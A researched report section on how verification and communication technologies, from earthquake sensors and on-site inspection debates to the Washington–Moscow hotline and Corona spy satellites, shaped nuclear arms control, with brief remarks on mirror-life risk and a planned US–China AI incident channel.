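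Funders can do much the same for mirror life as long as it remains expensive. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that it is ten to 30 years away. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports a warning from UN advisers that continued progress could lower the cost and let more people try. A small team with private money would not need a grant, and its silence would not stand out as the physicists' silence did to Flerov, because it would never have published on the subject. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported a possible way to detect mirror life. Detecting the organism itself could warn of an escape, but only after someone had done the experiment the scientists wanted to prevent.

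## Earthquake sensors and the ban on nuclear tests

The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 ended the physicists' silence about fission, and restraint became the responsibility of governments. Their efforts to limit nuclear weapons soon centred on banning nuclear tests. For decades this goal hardly changed while the instruments for checking compliance improved enormously, so the test ban shows fairly clearly how much difference better instruments can make.

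### The Baruch plan, 1946

On 14 June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch told a new United Nations commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). He proposed an international authority that would own or manage every mine and plant that could lead to a bomb, and would send inspectors to look for hidden ones. Once the system worked, the United States would destroy its bombs. No country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

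The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later that countries should ban the bomb first. The Americans attacked this because his proposal left out international control. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, describes cables showing that in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies. But they would have worked within the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. On 30 December the commission adopted its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a contemporary newspaper story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan still needed the Security Council's approval and never got it.

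Some of Washington's allies blamed the Americans. Time reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands disliked their inflexibility over the veto. But softer terms would probably not have saved the plan. In August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko wrote much later that Stalin would never have given it up and did not expect President Truman to give up American weapons either. The plan also asked Moscow to open its territory while the United States still had its bombs, a commitment problem that no instrument of 1946 or of today could have solved.

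### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

A test ban required much less, since a government could keep its bombs and stop only the explosions it needed to develop new ones. Tests in the air were also hard to hide because they scattered radioactive dust, which American aircraft picked up within days of the first Soviet test in 1949. Underground tests, which the United States began in 1957, usually kept their dust in the ground. Outsiders had to detect them mainly with seismometers, which record ground movement.

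An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault, which pushes the ground in some directions and pulls it in others. If the first movement at every station is a push, the source was probably an explosion. Earthquakes also produce strong shear waves, which shake the rock from side to side and arrive after the faster compression waves, while explosions produce relatively weak shear waves. When an earthquake and an explosion produce equally strong compression waves, the earthquake usually sends much stronger slow waves along the earth's surface, because it breaks a larger area of rock over a longer time.

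Depth also helps distinguish nuclear tests from earthquakes, since many earthquakes start far below the deepest borehole. Location alone is seldom enough. A map in Dengler (2026), from a geologist's newspaper column, *Not My Fault*, shows the ten Chinese tests of 1990–96 in a region that also has natural earthquakes.

These methods work well for strong signals, but a weak signal may reach only a few stations, and background noise can hide the first push. Earthquakes are roughly ten times as common for each step down in magnitude, so a modest gain in sensitivity brings many more doubtful events. Seismometers also cannot distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same strength. Only radioactive material, usually gas that leaks from the test site, can prove that an explosion was nuclear.

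### Three inspections or seven

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out whether a test ban could be verified. They agreed that 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships could identify most underground explosions above 5 kilotons (5,000 tonnes of TNT). They expected that the instruments would still be unable to distinguish 20 to 100 earthquakes of that size from explosions each year, so inspectors would have to visit those sites. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened negotiations that autumn and stopped testing while they talked.

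The agreement among the scientists soon weakened. New American tests in Nevada produced weaker signals than the experts had expected based on the first underground test, so an explosion of a given size was easier to mistake for an earthquake. Soviet negotiators refused to reopen the 1958 findings. American physicists then calculated that an explosion in a large underground cavity would send a much weaker signal through the rock. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the quarrel wrecked a summit where leaders had hoped to make progress on the ban. Moscow resumed testing in September 1961, and Washington followed within weeks.

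By early 1963 the two sides were only a few inspections a year apart. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections and Washington asked for seven, down from about 20 a few years earlier. Washington had lowered its number partly because better seismology had shown American researchers that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests than analysts had thought. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had privately told a Soviet diplomat that a few inspections would be enough. Dean denied it. Khrushchev felt that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept inspections and then been tricked.

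The practical difference between three and seven inspections a year was smaller than it looked. Suppose the instruments left 50 doubtful events a year on Soviet territory, and inspectors chose among them at random. If a government hid one test a year, inspectors would have a 6 per cent chance of visiting the right site each year with three visits, and a 14 per cent chance with seven. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such visit would be 46 per cent with three a year and 78 per cent with seven. Inspectors would pick the most suspicious events, which would raise these odds, but they might also visit the right site and find nothing. Either number would have made a long series of secret tests risky without ruling out an isolated one.

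The two governments gave up on a full ban, and in August 1963 they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each party could detect such tests with its own aircraft, sensors and, soon, satellites, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

That division fits Coe and Vaynman's theory closely, since the parties banned the tests they could detect from outside and left out the one kind that required access to monitor. But the unsolved monitoring problem also suited military leaders on both sides, who wanted to keep testing. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had alarmed the public, but it did little to slow the arms race. The United States carried out about two-thirds of its 1,054 tests after signing it.

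### Who decides how much checking is enough

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher, who has written a history of these disputes, argues that the quality of the instruments does not by itself determine what counts as adequate verification, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026). Scientists can say what a network will probably miss, how hard cheating would be and how often false alarms will occur. Governments, legislatures and generals then decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Daley makes the same point about 1963, when neither of the proposed numbers of yearly inspections, three and seven, came from a technical expert.

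Both sides in the dispute over muffled explosions used correct physics. A cavity could muffle a blast, but how much this mattered in practice depended on uncertain assumptions about the geology, the construction of the cavity and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as decisive. Supporters stressed how difficult the scheme would be and what a government would lose if others caught it.

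Daley also describes a cycle that better sensors may not break. Fear of espionage limits access, limited access leaves uncertainty, and opponents use the uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the fear of espionage.

The later history supports Gallagher on the whole. In 1958 the experts worried about explosions of 5,000 tonnes. In 2026 the United States accused China over one that it estimated at about ten tonnes. Detection had improved greatly, and the argument had moved to explosions that instruments still could not identify. Part of this shift was reasonable, because the final treaty bans explosions of any size. The military value of a small test matters too, and a country that has carried out more than a thousand tests learns less from another one than a country that has carried out 45. The standard is therefore a political choice, though some choices are easier to defend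 than others.

### Learning to measure together

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons. The treaty stalled in the American Senate over claims of Soviet cheating, as Arms Control Wonk recounts, and did not come into force until 1990. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, estimates that each side carried out about 300 more underground tests in the meantime.

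Much of the evidence of cheating came from a measurement error. American analysts had calibrated their estimates in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. The rock under the main Soviet test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, weakens them less, so Soviet explosions looked larger than they were. In 1988 each government let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, which helped settle the question. This kind of false alarm is a danger in Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce's theory, and more accurate instruments helped the agreement by clearing the Soviet Union of suspicion.

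Private scientists had prepared the way in 1986, when an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismometers near Semipalatinsk while Moscow had paused its own tests. Soviet officials had long resisted such access but changed their minds after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power.

The scientists also built a system before governments were ready to use it. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades designing and testing a worldwide monitoring network. In a 1984 trial, countries exchanged short summaries of their readings over weather services' circuits. In 1991 they exchanged full recordings, and from 1995 many stations sent data continuously to a centre near Washington. Faster communication clearly helped here by letting one office compare the same faint signal at stations on several continents within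 hours.

The group's experience also shows that a good monitoring system is not enough to bring about a treaty. The group had largely finished its design years before the major powers agreed to negotiate, which they did only after the Soviet Union collapsed. But when negotiations began in 1994, the diplomats did not have to repeat the arguments of 1958, and they finished in under three years.

### The 1996 treaty and its network

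The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion. India blocked it at the Geneva conference, which works by consensus, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly. The assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to three, with India, Bhutan and Libya against (Peace and Health Blog, 2026).

Its monitoring network will have 337 facilities when complete, of which 307 are now certified, according to the CTBTO (2026), the organisation in Vienna that runs it. The network includes 170 seismic stations, and other stations detect sound waves in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, or airborne radioactive particles and gas. It can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb, although its designers aimed only for 1,000 tonnes. All member states can use the data, including those that cannot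 afford spy satellites.

North Korea, which has not signed the treaty, provided the main test of the network. According to the CTBTO, the network detected all six of the country's announced nuclear explosions between 2006 and 2017. More than 20 seismic stations recorded the first, which was probably equivalent to less than 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and a station in Canada found traces of radioactive gas about two weeks later. The network found no such gas after the second, in 2009, so the evidence was only seismic. These results show that the sensors work, but they provide less evidence that the network would catch a country trying to hide a test, because North Korea announced its tests and made no attempt to muffle them. Detection also did not restrain North Korea, which had promised the treaty's members nothing and accepted the sanctions that followed.

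A harder case came in May 1998, when India announced two tests of less than a kiloton. Seismologists elsewhere found no sign of them. Either the explosions were smaller than India said or the instruments of the time failed to detect them.

The network can also help clear a country falsely suspected of testing. At a treaty conference in September 2025, the network's head, Robert Floyd, said it had helped refute rumours that earthquakes in Iran were nuclear tests (Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, 2025).

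The treaty allows on-site inspections of doubtful events. Any member state may request one, and 30 of the 51 members of an executive council must approve it. No country has a veto, a condition Baruch demanded in 1946. But inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force, which requires ratification by all 44 states on a list of those with nuclear reactors. Nine are blocking it: China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Tonga's ratification in July 2026 brought the total to 179, according to the CTBTO, but Tonga is not among the 44.

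The American Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999. Senators cited the reliability of American weapons and doubts that cheating by other countries could be detected. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to put itself on an equal footing with the United States, according to SWP. It remains a signatory. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that Moscow blames Washington for the treaty's failure to take effect.

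### A signal below the threshold

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon "to start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests warheads, and that later statements left unclear whether Trump meant explosions or missile launches. Energy Secretary Chris Wright soon played down the announcement.

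In February 2026 American officials gave more detail about their allegation that China had secretly set off a nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur test site on 22 June 2020. Their public evidence was a magnitude 2.75 seismic event recorded by a station in Kazakhstan about 450 miles away (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

Floyd confirmed that the network had recorded two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart, but said they were far too weak for the network to determine their cause. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published its ambassador's denial. Jeffrey Lewis, an independent expert, told NPR (2026) that he had found no sign of an explosion in the public seismic data. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found none in satellite images either. SWP, however, thinks the pair of signals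 fits neither an earthquake nor ordinary mining and that a muffled nuclear explosion is plausible, though it accepts that the evidence is inconclusive.

The sensors worked in this case, but their data did not settle whether China had conducted a nuclear test. Inspectors could have looked for radioactive gas or drilled into the site in 2020, but no inspection was possible because China and the United States, among others, had not ratified the treaty. The American government may have better evidence that it keeps secret, since releasing it would reveal how it monitors China.

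The nuclear powers could do more to check on each other without waiting for the treaty. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the agency that oversees the American nuclear weapons laboratories, suggested that the United States, Russia and China observe each other's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors. These experiments use plutonium but stop short of a chain reaction, so the treaty allows them. SWP reports that China and Russia declined an invitation to visit the American site. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment to help the United States recognise muffled tests.

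### Why testing nearly stopped

Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature. Since then, India and Pakistan have tested in 1998 and North Korea between 2006 and September 2017, on ten occasions in all. No country openly tested in the first nine months of 2026, and the United States took no active steps to resume explosive testing, according to *The CTBT at 30* (2026), remarks by the head of the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports the treaty. The treaty's supporters can fairly say that it has worked without being in force, though a sceptic can answer that testing would have stopped anyway.

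The dates at first suggest that earthquake sensors did little to end nuclear testing. The Soviet Union stopped in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, all before negotiations on a ban began. The end of the Cold War and domestic politics explain those decisions better than sensors do. The United States also gave up little, because it had little left to learn from explosions and a ban helps preserve its lead. It now spends $10–16 billion a year on computer simulation, laser facilities and other work to keep its weapons reliable without testing. Experts quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) warned that if the United States resumed full testing, other countries would follow and have a chance to catch up.

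France and China are harder for the sceptic to explain. Both carried out a last series of tests in 1995 and 1996, despite international protests, and then stopped and signed the treaty. They evidently still found tests useful and expected the treaty to bind them. China in particular gave up a great deal, because it had tested only 45 times. It is the best evidence that the treaty restrains anyone, if it has kept to the ban since. If the American accusation is true, China has given up only the tests that the sensors can detect.

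Even then, the sensors would have limited China to explosions too small to show that a large new warhead works. Any test above about 500 tonnes would become public within hours, and rivals could respond long before the tester gained much from it. The American, Russian and other national systems could probably provide most of this warning without the shared network. The network adds evidence that does not come from one of the rivals, which matters most when one of them makes an accusation.

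The American moratorium allows the United States to resume testing if another state tests, and SWP notes that the accusations against China and Russia might supply the legal justification. An event that the network can detect but not identify could therefore help end thirty years of restraint. Floyd told diplomats in Geneva that testing had been a race in which everyone "would come in last" (Floyd (2026), in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*). His organisation is also short of money, because the United States had not paid its 2026 contribution when SWP published its study in August.

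## Hotlines between governments since 1963

A hotline carries only what governments choose to tell each other, unlike a seismometer, which records an explosion whether or not the country that caused it cooperates. Hotlines are therefore a test of what communication can do without monitoring. The telegrams between Wilhelm and Nicholas in July 1914 were already a kind of direct line, and they did not prevent a war. The diplomats who set up the first modern hotline wanted faster communication, a narrower aim than peace. Their governments had just come through a crisis in which an urgent letter took half a day to arrive.

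### Letters during the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. On 22 October President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. Four days later Nikita Khrushchev privately offered to withdraw them if the United States promised not to invade the island. Time stamps from the American embassy in Moscow on the *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962) show that the offer travelled slowly at first.

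| Washington time | Moscow time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October, 9:43 a.m. | 4:43 p.m. | A messenger delivers Khrushchev's letter to the American embassy in Moscow |
| Noon | 7 p.m. | The embassy dates its telegram containing the English translation |
| About 6 p.m. | 1 a.m., 27 October | The first part reaches the State Department |
| About 9 p.m. | 4 a.m. | The last part arrives |
| 27 October, about 10 a.m. | 5 p.m. | Moscow radio broadcasts a second letter with a new demand |
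| 8:05 p.m. | 3:05 a.m., 28 October | Kennedy's reply to the first letter leaves for Moscow |
| 28 October, 9 a.m. | 5 p.m. | Moscow radio broadcasts Khrushchev's agreement to remove the missiles |

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says Khrushchev's first letter was delayed by more than eleven hours. His second letter demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. According to *Cuban Missile Crisis*, published by JFK: The Last Speech, Soviet leaders feared an invasion and broadcast the second letter because they did not want to wait for translation and telegraphy. Kennedy therefore heard the harsher public demand before he had answered the milder private one.

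If Khrushchev's first letter had arrived within an hour, Kennedy could have replied that afternoon, before Khrushchev also demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey. But the delay was only part of the problem. Kennedy wanted to accept the trade over Turkey, and his advisers objected, partly because Khrushchev had broadcast the proposal, so every ally knew that Washington might bargain away Turkish defences. Kennedy publicly accepted the terms of the first letter, while his brother Robert, the attorney general, privately assured the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the missiles in Turkey would go too. A fast, private line would have helped more than a radio broadcast.

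The improvised channels were slow and could also mislead. Dobrynin recalled that he gave his coded cables to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle and hoped the man would not stop to chat with a girl. On 26 October Aleksandr Fomin, the head of Soviet intelligence in Washington, discussed a similar deal over lunch with John Scali, a television reporter. American officials took this for an official feeler, and Khrushchev's letter seemed to confirm it when it arrived in Washington that evening. But the letter had reached the embassy hours before the lunch. Soviet files opened in the 1990s suggest that Moscow had not authorised the proposal, and each man said the other had made it.

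Earlier that autumn, Khrushchev had used another channel to lie to the Americans. Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer who often met Robert Kennedy, had passed on Khrushchev's assurance that the weapons going to Cuba were only defensive. American aerial photographs later showed that they included ballistic missiles.

### The Washington–Moscow line

The two governments signed an agreement on a direct link in Geneva on 20 June 1963. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward in arms control". According to FAS's *Hotline*, each government promised to keep its end working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. The limited test ban followed within seven weeks, but the hotline deserves little credit for it because diplomats had been negotiating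 over nuclear tests for five years.

The hotline connected teleprinters, not the famous red telephones, and each leader wrote in his own language. Text gave translators time to work and leaders time to think, and it left a record that advisers could reread. A voice call would have pushed two people who shared no language to answer at once, a danger critics of the diplomatic telegraph had complained about in the previous century.

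The two countries continued to prefer text as they upgraded the equipment. They agreed in 1971 to add satellite circuits, which came into service in 1978. According to the official commentary on the *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984), fax machines could send messages far faster than teleprinters and could also send maps and drawings. Since 2008 the line has carried email, and the operators use a chat program to coordinate.

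### What leaders did with it

The first serious use of the hotline came on 5 June 1967, when Israel attacked Egypt and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, later recalled that the line ended at the Pentagon and that he had to order an extension to the White House. The American operators had asked their Moscow colleagues how to address Kosygin, so Johnson's reply began "Comrade Kosygin", which some of the Russians took as a joke.

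On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, and American carrier aircraft took off towards it. Johnson used the line to tell Kosygin that the aircraft were on a rescue mission. The official commentary printed with the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) says the line helped to prevent a misunderstanding about American fleet movements in the Mediterranean. Conditions were especially favourable for a hotline because both governments wanted to stay out of the war, Johnson's account was true, and Moscow could compare it with what its own ships saw.

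On 10 June, Kosygin warned over the hotline that unless Israel stopped its advance into Syria within hours, the Soviet Union would take "necessary actions, including military". An American diplomat checked the Russian text to confirm the last two words. Johnson replied calmly that he was pressing Israel to stop, and sent the Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast. Israel ceased fire that day. Dobrynin wrote in his memoirs that the line had been invaluable in keeping the two governments in contact, and McNamara remembered how close they had come to war. Because Johnson also moved the fleet, the messages alone can't be credited with the outcome. Fearon's theory suggests that Moscow would have paid more attention to the ships than to the messages, because moving ships was risky.

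Leaders also used the line during the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, but not at the worst moment. On 24 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, suggested in a letter that he might act alone and send troops to Egypt. Dobrynin read it to the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, over an ordinary telephone. The United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide without using the hotline to explain why. In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter used the line to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Brezhnev's reply arrived promptly but falsely claimed that the Afghan government had invited his troops, who had just killed its leader.

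### Rules at sea and risk reduction centres

During the 1960s American and Soviet warships often steered at each other to force the other to turn away, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships twice in two days. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, signal their intentions and not aim guns or missiles at passing ships in mock attacks. Naval officers from both sides met annually to go over complaints. American counts of serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the mid-1970s. Incidents may have fallen partly because relations were improving, but the annual meetings continued after relations worsened. The agreement worked less well when a confrontation was deliberate. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to contest their right to be there.

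In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in Washington and Moscow. Staff at these centres exchange routine notices, such as warnings of missile test launches. Because they use the link regularly, they know that the equipment works and can spot a missing notice, which is harder with a line kept for emergencies. But a notice must also reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crews.

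### Unanswered and severed lines

The American and Chinese presidents have had a hotline since 1998. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials, who did not take his calls. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, a senior White House official, complained that the hotline had "just rung in an empty room for hours upon hours". In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but Beijing refused.

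Chinese officers are hardest to reach in the first hours of a crisis, partly because they rarely have authority to speak before the leadership has agreed on a position. Beijing also objects on strategic grounds that if phone calls make American patrols near China's coast safer, there may be more of them. Chinese analysts compare this to giving seat belts to a reckless driver, and better telephones would not remove the objection.

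The two Koreas opened their first hotline in 1971, and the North has since cut or ignored it many times to send a message. In June 2020 it cut all the lines in protest at leaflets that activists had sent over the border by balloon, and a week later it blew up the building where officials from the two countries used to meet. It restored the lines in 2021, stopped answering within two weeks because of American and South Korean military exercises, resumed that October and stopped again in April 2023. Cutting a line is easy, and the North can later offer to restore it as if that were a concession. Because the North cuts the lines when relations are worst, they are unavailable when the South most needs them.

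### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The Indian and Pakistani armies have a hotline between their directors general of military operations, who normally talk every week. In February 2021, after discussions over the hotline, they announced that they would strictly observe a ceasefire along the frontier in Kashmir. India had counted more than 5,000 ceasefire violations in 2020, but after the announcement shooting almost stopped for four years. Secret talks between senior officials and India's standoff with Chinese troops in the Himalayas also contributed.

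On 7 May 2025 India struck targets in Pakistan, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian Kashmir. India's director general of military operations, Rajiv Ghai, later said he had tried to explain the strikes to his Pakistani counterpart, who rebuffed him and said a severe response was inevitable. Four days of drone, missile and air attacks followed. At 3:35 p.m. Indian time on 10 May the Pakistani director general called Ghai, and they agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m. Each side accused the other of violations that night, but the ceasefire then held.

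The same line failed on 7 May and succeeded on 10 May, so the difference was in what the governments wanted. But the line let them turn a decision into orders within 85 minutes. The governments still disagree about who brought about that decision. President Trump announced the ceasefire first and took credit for it, and Pakistan thanked him, but India insists that the two armies settled it directly.

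### What the evidence supports

There is little systematic evidence that hotlines reduce escalation. No well-known study isolates their effect, and one would be hard to carry out because few pairs of rivals have a hotline, they usually install it after a scare, and they keep most of the messages secret. The case for hotlines rests mainly on a few crises and the memories of people who handled them and were proud of doing so.

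Research on wartime talks offers an indirect comparison. In *Words of War* (2025), the political scientist Eric Min assembled a daily record of negotiation in 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He counted any exchange of offers between official representatives, whether or not the offers were sincere, and found 189 periods of talks. Of these, 49, about a quarter, ended the war. Talks ended the war 34 per cent of the time when the warring states sought them themselves, and 14 per cent of the time when outsiders had pressed for them.

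Min's explanation is that governments also negotiate for reasons unrelated to peace, such as gaining time or placating outsiders, and that outside pressure makes this easier because agreeing to talk no longer looks like weakness. Outsiders may also intervene in the wars that are hardest to settle, which would produce the same pattern. Either way, talks are weak evidence that anyone intends to stop fighting. A hotline makes talking easier still, so it should help governments that want to end a war and give the others another way to stall. However, Min studied wars that had already begun, so his data would not show whether a hotline had prevented one.

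### Lines with Russia and China in 2026

In June 2026 the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that the hotlines with Washington still worked, according to the Russian news site Life.ru. The broadcaster RT reported him saying the same week that the two countries had no dialogue on strategic stability, the diplomats' term for keeping nuclear war unlikely. Washington had broken off that dialogue after Russia invaded Ukraine. China's nuclear talks with the United States lapsed after one meeting in November 2023 because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a new dialogue on nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps for managing those risks.

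Washington and Beijing also agreed, after a summit in September, to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel would carry prompt notices of serious incidents involving either country's most advanced models. He gave no starting date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). A later EconoTimes article found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

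The closest precedent is a 1971 American–Soviet agreement that required each side to warn the other at once, mainly over the hotline, of any accidental or unauthorised launch or explosion that might start a nuclear war. A government whose missile was in flight would have had a strong reason to call. An AI company would be much more tempted to keep quiet after an accident, because the accident may stay hidden for months and reporting it would expose a weakness to a competitor.

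Bessent also said after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi had made a narrower agreement with President Joe Biden in 2024, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A hotline would let either country ask whether the other was keeping such a promise, but neither has explained how it could check the answer.

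## Spy satellites, inspectors and limits on nuclear missiles

The most plausible case of a technology allowing rivals to restrain themselves is the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit their long-range nuclear missiles. Each could count the other's launch sites by satellite, so neither had to take the other's word, as a government must when it asks a question over a hotline. Twenty years earlier, the Americans could hardly see into the Soviet Union at all.

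### Guessing at Soviet strength

According to Muszyński-Sulima's *Cold War in Space* (2023), the newest American maps of some Soviet regions dated from tsarist times. The Soviet security police caught most of the agents the United States sent in after the war, and Washington gave up sending them in 1954. A 1946 intelligence report on Soviet military power described any such report as "at best an educated guesswork".

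American guesses about Soviet strength tended to be too high. In the 1950s officials feared a "bomber gap", a Soviet lead in aircraft that could drop nuclear bombs on the United States. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bombers, urged the president to consider striking first. President Truman had also thought seriously about a first strike, according to his private journals.

At the 1955 Geneva summit, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange complete plans of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. This "Open Skies" offer would have calmed American fears, but Nikita Khrushchev rejected it. Muszyński-Sulima explains that Soviet spies had little trouble getting into American institutions, so Moscow would have given up its secrecy and learned little in return.

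Eisenhower had the photographs taken without Soviet permission. The Air Force launched 516 camera balloons, but only 34 produced anything useful. The U-2 spy plane did much better from 1956, but its flights broke international law and ended when the Soviet Union shot one down in May 1960. Moscow had unintentionally set a precedent for satellites in October 1957, when Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, passed over the United States several times without anyone's consent. That made it hard for the Soviet government to object to American satellites later. A 1967 treaty on outer space settled the legal question. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*, the United States accepted a package of rules, including a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, partly to secure the right to fly reconnaissance satellites over other countries.

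### The missile gap

The rocket that launched Sputnik could also carry a nuclear warhead to America. In 1958 American analysts thought the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles within about three years, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

That August, after a long run of failures, Corona became the first American spy satellite to succeed. It photographed the Soviet Union and dropped the film by parachute in a capsule, which an aircraft caught in mid-air. Borowitz (2021) notes that the first successful mission collected more imagery of the country in two days than the U-2 had on all its flights. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25, which put the United States far ahead. The true number may have been as low as four.

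In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson said satellite photographs alone were worth ten times the cost of the whole space programme, because "tonight we know how many missiles the enemy has". He said earlier guesses had been badly wrong and had led the country to build weapons it did not need. But the Corona satellites did not stop the American build-up. By 1967 the United States had more than a thousand land-based long-range missiles, and it had installed almost all of them after learning that the supposed Soviet lead in missiles did not exist. The Air Force had wanted several thousand, so better information may have helped civilian officials refuse the rest.

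Corona reassured Washington, but it may also have helped bring on the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev had always known that he was behind, but he had boasted of turning out missiles like sausages, and the boast was useful while the Americans half believed it. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States was much stronger. A year later Khrushchev was installing shorter-range missiles in Cuba, and many historians think that one of his motives was to close the gap Gilpatric had described.

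### From the freeze proposal to SALT I

In January 1964 Lyndon Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze the numbers and characteristics of their long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences. The Soviet Union refused. Eight years later Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements, together called SALT I. One froze the number of missile launchers, and the other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each country to two small missile defence sites.

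| | Freeze proposal, 1964 | SALT I, 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| **What it limited** | Numbers and characteristics of missiles, bombers and defences | Numbers of missile launchers and of anti-missile sites |
| **How the parties would check** | Inspectors at factories and other sites | Each side's own satellites and sensors |
| **Balance at the time** | The United States had about four times as many long-range land-based missiles | The Soviet Union had more launchers, the United States more warheads and bombers |
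| **Result** | Soviet refusal | Both signed |

Coe and Vaynman compare the two negotiations because they involved the same countries and weapons, but satellites had improved so much by 1972 that neither side needed inspectors. Early Corona cameras could pick out objects about 12 metres across, and by 1967 they could pick out objects less than two metres across. A missile silo takes more than a year to dig, so a satellite passing over every few weeks would photograph it long before it was ready.

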